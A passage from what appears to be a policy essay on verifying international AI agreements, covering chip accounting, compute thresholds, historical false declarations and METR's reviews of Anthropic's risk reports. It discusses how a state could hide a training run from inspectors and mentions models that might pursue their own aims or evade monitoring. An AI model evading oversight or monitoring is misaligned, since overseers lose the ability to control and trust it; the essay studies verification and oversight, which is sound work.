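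| Sealed tests of models | Evaluations | Basic versions close; current chips may not withstand attack by a state |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they covered needed years of research before they could be used. But they thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed the design of network taps and the analysis of what they record as open problems. They also warned that states could probably defeat the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress.

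Methods that depend on people can reveal a wider range of violations than the other methods that are ready. An engineer might know about a hidden site, a mislabelled training run or a test result that managers suppressed. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes would be, because that depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are.

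Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent ways of verifying compliance, so that a violator would have to defeat all of them. If three independent checks each caught half of all violations, only one violation in eight would escape. More would escape if the checks shared a weakness. For example, power meters and network taps both miss any chips they aren't attached to.

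### A calculation: 40,000 missing chips

Suppose that factory records show a state has received 540,000 AI chips and it declares 500,000. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, which is about what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this speed. In 90 days the 40,000 missing chips could perform

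$$40{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

operations, where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

About 7% of the chips are missing, but they could complete a training run above California's threshold in three months. This depends heavily on how fast and how long the chips run. At 30% of full speed, they would perform 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, just below the threshold, while six months at 40% would give 2.5 × 10²⁶. Because newer chips are faster, a declaration has to give the types of chip as well as the number.

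Inspectors would first look for ordinary explanations. Some chips might have failed, and others might be in warehouses or on their way to a customer. A running H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 40,000 would draw about 56 megawatts. Demand of that size at one undeclared site would be a useful lead, though it could also come from a factory.

Whether 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations is enough to worry about depends on how much compute an advanced model needs, which outsiders had mostly been guessing at. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's models (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude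 training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures (凤凰网).

The table shows what this means for the example. It keeps the same assumptions about the speed of the chips.

| Size of training run | Operations | Time on 40,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EU notification threshold | 10²⁵ | 7 days | 3,200 |
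| California threshold, above most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 72 days | 32,000 |
| One outsider's working figure for Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7 months | 96,000 |
| One estimate for leading models | 10²⁷ | 2 years | 322,000 |

The last estimate appears in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), published two days before Kaplan's article. By that estimate, the missing chips would need two years to produce a leading model. If the most relevant comparison is a typical Claude model of 2026, the chips would need less than three months.

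Both figures could be right, because Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, and the others could be larger. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's strongest models probably took more than 10²⁶ operations. The 3 × 10²⁶ in the table is his working figure for one of them.

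A hidden project would also need compute for the experiments that developers run before they know what to train. These experiments use a great deal of compute, and Anthropic's figure does not seem to include them, although it does include the later stages of training the model itself, according to the LessWrong discussion. The project's staff would also have to train models about as efficiently as Anthropic's staff do. The 72 days in the table is therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

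### How efficiency gains weaken a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), researchers placed many models on a common scale of capability and compared their scores with the compute used to train them. The amount needed for the same capability falls about sixfold each year, according to Epoch AI, the research group that led the work. If a model takes $T_0$ operations today, an equally capable one will take

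$$T(y) = \frac{T_0}{6^{\,y}}$$

after $y$ years. The next table applies this to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations at the start, with no improvement in the chips.

| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Share of a stock of 540,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 1% |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | 0.17% |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.03% |

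At the start, inspectors could rule out a hidden run of this kind by accounting for just over 94% of the chips. Two years later, they would have to account for more than 99.8%. The hidden stock would also be smaller than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee. Scher and Thiergart had warned that inspectors might need to monitor fairly small data centres, because several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together.

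The sixfold rate is uncertain. Epoch AI calculated it by combining its scale with data on how much compute developers had used, and Anthropic now says that outside estimates for its models were typically too high. If all the estimates were too high by the same factor, the rate would not change, but if those for recent models were more inflated than those for older ones, efficiency has improved faster than Epoch AI calculated. The trend may also not continue, and a secret project might not learn of each improvement.

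An agreement could slow the spread of improvements by keeping them secret, but according to backslashN, a proposal called Plan A would make them public, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If smaller, unmonitored groups were enough, publication would help a hidden project. backslashN called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another commenter concluded that a pause in AI development could not last as long as hoped under Plan A.

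Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If they appear only in models that take 10²⁷ operations, inspectors can for now look for stocks of hundreds of thousands of chips. Efficiency gains would eventually reduce that number too, so counting chips would assure states only for a limited time.

### Lower thresholds and other measures

Regulators could lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for California's law, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish said that relying on the higher figure alone could miss capable models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that a 10²⁵ threshold could burden smaller developers and so favour richer laboratories.

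That dispute concerns American law, where a regulator can ask a company for its records. Between rival states, a lower threshold would bring more models under the agreement, but inspectors would also have to find smaller violations. A state could train a model just above 10²⁵ operations in 90 days with about 3,200 chips, a tenth of the number it would need for 10²⁶. The declarations would also have to specify how to count an operation. Nesov notes that Nvidia's new Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many operations in an 8-bit number format as in the 16-bit one, whereas the ratio for older chips was usually two.

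OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss as well. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Companies would agree on a series of limits and not go below each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss also reflects efficiency improvements in pretraining.

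Kaplan welcomed the idea but described its weaknesses. Loss does not measure the effect of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model to solve problems and carry out tasks. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which might create safety risks. Companies calculate loss on different collections of text, so two states would have to agree on a common test to compare their figures.

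Anthropic would instead combine measures of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI they do. These measures track the dangers more closely than a count of operations does, but they are much harder for a rival to check. Inspectors can count chips without seeing a model, but to learn what the model can do, they need access to it or have to trust the developer.

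## Which lessons from the earlier cases hold for AI declarations

The table lists eight official accounts that turned out to be wrong and how long each one stood. The Greek and Chinese ones may not have been deliberate lies.

| Declaration | Who could see it | Independent data | Who exposed it | How long it stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whale catches, from 1948 | Whaling statistics bureau and other whaling countries | Very little: two metal tags, vanishing humpbacks | Soviet biologists and Alexei Yablokov, 1993 | 45 years |
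| Japanese sperm whale lengths, from 1960 | The same | Soviet catch records, secret until the 1990s | Researchers, 2015 | About 55 years |
| Soviet denials of a biological weapons programme, illegal from 1975 | Other governments | Satellite images; victims' addresses, which outsiders obtained only in 1992 | Vladimir Pasechnik, 1989; Boris Yeltsin, 1992 | 14 years to the defection, 17 to the admission |
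| North Korea's plutonium, 1992 | International Atomic Energy Agency | Samples from equipment and waste | Inspectors | About 2 months |
| Iraq's denial of biological weapons, 1991 | UN inspectors and Security Council | Records of imported growth medium | Inspectors, then documents released after Hussein Kamel's defection | 4 years |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | Chemical weapons inspectors | Samples and interviews | Inspectors, with a new government's help | Under a year to the first doubts, over 12 to the hidden bombs |
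| Greece's 2008 deficit, reported in 2009 | Eurostat and the public | Little, since Eurostat could not yet audit the accounts | A new Greek government | 6 months to the first large revision |
| China's CFC-11 production, from about 2013 | Parties to the ozone treaty | Measurements of the gas in the air | Atmospheric scientists, 2018 | About 5 years |

Outsiders had samples, import records or air measurements to test the accounts of North Korea, Iraq and China, and those accounts were exposed as false within five years. The Soviet and Japanese accounts lasted 14 years or more. Greece's false figures were exposed quickly because of an election. Independent data seem to have mattered a great deal, but eight cases cannot establish a rule, and the table doesn't include lies that nobody has exposed.

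### Are unverified declarations between rivals worth anything?

AI declarations are worth little as evidence of compliance, because violators and honest states file nearly the same clean report. Rivals should still seek them, because a specific false statement gives others something to disprove. North Korea's declaration did this, while Iraq's flat denial did not. A detailed lie is also harder to maintain, which is probably why Soviet officials had to report whale catches that never happened as well as hide real ones.

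A detailed declaration also needs independent evidence to check it against. The Soviet whaling reports were detailed, but they misled people for decades because outsiders could not check the carcasses. North Korea's details were useful because the inspectors had samples to compare them with.

An AI declaration should cover facts that somebody else also records. A chip's manufacturer knows its serial number and delivery date, and a power company knows how much electricity a data centre uses. A promise to develop AI responsibly can't be checked against anyone else's records.

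Claims about a model's risks are harder to test than claims about chips. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the current talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is getting ahead of the science. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on a safety test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test, so two governments could exchange such scores in good faith and still learn little about the risks of each other's models.

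### Does secrecy help governments lie?

The whaling figures are strong evidence that a wider readership does not make a government less likely to lie in a report. The other whaling countries received the figures, and they were still false. North Korea's declaration went to an inspectorate and was exposed as false faster than any other in the table. In 1988 Soviet health officials presented their false account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak to more than 200 American specialists, but withheld the victims' addresses, which the specialists needed to check it.

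Publication does still help readers to notice omissions, such as a data centre missing from the list.

Two good arguments support confidential reporting. A government may admit a mistake to inspectors if the admission will not become public. An honest declaration may also contain secrets. A full list of AI data centres could help an enemy choose targets, and details of a training run could help a competitor copy it.

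Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the second argument about AI companies. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information on compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead it has started to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR publishes its conclusions.

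### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic periodically publishes a redacted report on the risks from its own models, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. These reviews are the closest current equivalent to an outside check on an AI declaration, although the company invited the reviewer and no treaty is involved.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. They worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think the evidence was strong enough to rule out misaligned models with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version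 made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public version would probably have overrated the monitoring, even if every sentence in it was true. This case is better evidence that secrecy is dangerous than the whaling reports are, because what Anthropic held back changed the reviewers' opinion.

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the effect as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly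 two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody had stated a falsehood, and a state that wanted to stay on the right side of a treaty limit could use the same kind of wording.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic, with access to staff, internal training data and the test scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this because the information could help other AI developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

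METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust. A treaty body could adopt the same rule for states, keeping the evidence confidential but always disclosing whether anything was withheld and whether its findings depended significantly on it.

Other terms of these reviews would not suit a treaty. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it, though it did neither. In the later assessment, it could decline individual requests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a new threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's own safety policy. Verification would be unlikely to expose violations by a state that could veto findings, refuse inspectors' requests and set its own limits.

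### How much inspection can a rival accept?

Confidentiality does not help if the inspector works for the rival. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control.

Their model's condition for a state to stay honest, solved for $\tau$, the chance that monitors detect a round of arming that has not yet produced a weapon, is

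$$\tau \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left[\frac{\delta\lambda(W-V)-k}{\delta S}-\lambda\right]$$

Suppose that a round of secret arming succeeds with a probability $\lambda$ of 0.2, that the advantage $W-V$ of being armed over being caught is 6, that the effort costs $k = 0.1$, that the other side can offer at most $S = 2$ for compliance, and that $\delta$, the discount on the future, is 0.9. Monitors then have to detect at least 43% of these efforts. If the state's generals believe that any inspection able to detect more than 30% would also expose its defences, no deal is possible. If the deal were worth twice as much ($S = 4$), a detection rate of 9% would be enough. (The numbers are invented, and the 30% ceiling simplifies the security half of the argument.)

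Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had something to hide. Between the wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

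They explain the interwar limits on large warships the same way, saying spies could reliably verify them. Spies may have been less reliable than that, since the United States reportedly missed most of Japan's violations of the naval treaty.

The trade-off between verification and secrecy would be mild for some AI declarations and severe for others. An inspector who counts chips learns where a data centre is and how big it is, which a rival can often find out anyway. An inspector who reads code or tests a model may learn how to build one. A visitor could also leave with a copy of the model, a danger that hardly arises at a missile base. Sealed tests are meant to avoid this, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a state, so a first agreement would do better to focus on what inspectors can count without seeing the code or the model.

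### Will insiders speak up?

Pasechnik and the Soviet whale biologists revealed what outsiders had only suspected. But insiders are not always necessary, and they often come forward late. Iraq had already abandoned its complete denial when Kamel defected, and the whale biologists made their records public only after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which could have punished them.

Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes that would let staff privately report a narrow set of violations to inspectors, though they are unsure how well these would work. Scher and Thiergart are more confident and expect both whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective.

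Some laws already protect AI whistleblowers. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to retaliate against staff working on serious risks who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's AI Act extends the Union's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act.

These laws protect people from their employers, but someone who revealed a secret government project to a foreign inspector would need protection from the state, and might be guilty of espionage under its laws. Pasechnik had to leave his country. A treaty could require each party to exempt reports to the inspectorate from its secrecy laws and to let witnesses emigrate with their families. A government that planned to cheat might ignore the promise, but its refusal to make one would at least be informative.

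The number of witnesses matters as well. If $n$ people know about a violation and each independently has a probability $r$ of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is

$$P = 1-(1-r)^n$$

If $r$ is 1%, the chance is 99% for 500 people, about 40% for 50 and about 10% for ten. It would be even lower for a small group that the government had picked for loyalty. The Soviet biological programme had 40 to 50 facilities, so its $r$ must have been far below 1%.

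A hidden AI project could have few witnesses who understood it. The people who obtained, installed and powered the chips would not need to know what the chips were for. Automation may also reduce the number of researchers. METR estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace of research by October 2026, according to Brinsa. So far AI mainly helps people do research, although staff described early signs of more independent work in parts of model training. A project that needs hundreds of engineers today may need far fewer in a few years, so states should not rely on whistleblowers as their main safeguard.

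Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work but might be extremely difficult for future ones. Such training would not stop a state that trained its own model without this restriction, but it might inconvenience a project that relied on another country's models.

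### What can a treaty body do with odd figures?

The whaling commission's scientists left most of the odd Soviet data out of their analysis, and nobody made the Soviet Union explain it. An AI treaty body would often face odd data. If 300 data centres reported every month and a statistical test wrongly flagged 1% of honest reports, the body would have 36 false alarms a year. It would have to follow up on alarms without accusing a state of cheating each time.

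The simplest remedy is to require every state to answer some follow-up questions in every round, so that a question about a strange figure is not an insult. METR works in much the same way. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. One of its follow-ups helped Anthropic discover that some of its own staff had misunderstood how training might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor, which might not have happened if METR had begun by alleging deception.

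A treaty body also needs to be able to report that a declaration may be true but is not established by the evidence in it. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that the report's own evidence did not establish this. Among other problems, the company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR based its agreement partly on evidence that had appeared since the report. Politicians missed the difference between an unproven declaration and a false one when they took the UN inspectors' list of unresolved issues in Iraq as evidence of weapons.

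If the answers are poor, the body could re-run more samples of the declared work or inspect the chips again before it makes a finding about the state's motives. If the state refuses to cooperate, Baker and colleagues note that others could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The procedural rule seems safer, because a state may obstruct inspectors for reasons other than hiding a violation, as Coe and Vaynman think Iraq did. The rule would allow a penalty for not answering without requiring anyone to claim they know what the answer would have been.

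A slow procedure also gives a guilty government time, as it did for Syria and the Soviet whaling delegation. The chemical weapons organisation gave Syria a 90-day deadline in 2020. The 40,000 missing chips in the earlier example could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time, with more than two weeks to spare.

The deadlines for answering questions about AI declarations would therefore have to be days or weeks, and missing one would have to carry an automatic consequence. The state might have to switch off the chips concerned until it had explained them. The treaty body would have to decide when this applied, because a rival with that power could shut down the other side's data centres by asking enough questions. The rule would still work only for chips that inspectors knew about.

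### Where AI differs from whales and weapons

AI changes within months, so a review can be out of date by the time it is published. Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even though Anthropic cooperated and METR was well informed, the review was published on 5 November, 113 days later, and Anthropic could have trained another model in that time.

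Corrected whale catch records are still useful to scientists after 50 years, but a correction to an AI declaration becomes much less useful within a year.

Software also leaves less evidence than plutonium or anthrax. A model is a file, and one with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the file need not change it, so inspectors may be unable to tell how many copies exist. A state also could not prove that it had deleted a forbidden model. Iraq had the same difficulty proving that it had destroyed its anthrax, but a state that kept one vial would have had to grow more.

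Scher and Thiergart propose using strong security to keep a model inside one data centre and monitoring the site closely. This could work for models that states declare, if the security is in place before anyone makes a copy. For a model trained in secret, inspectors would have to look for the chips that trained it or that run it, because serving many users or running thousands of AI agents takes a lot of hardware.

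The one way AI is easier to verify than most of the earlier cases is that advanced AI chips come from a few companies that keep sales records. By contrast, anyone with a ship could hunt whales, and a laboratory can grow bacteria from a small sample. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls help by concentrating the chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

Export controls also give excluded countries a reason to smuggle chips and build their own factories, whose records foreign inspectors could not assume were accurate. States that wanted to use the supply chain as an independent source of data would have to start keeping a shared inventory while most chips still come from a few companies. The longer they wait, the more chips inspectors will have to trace from the owners' own accounts.
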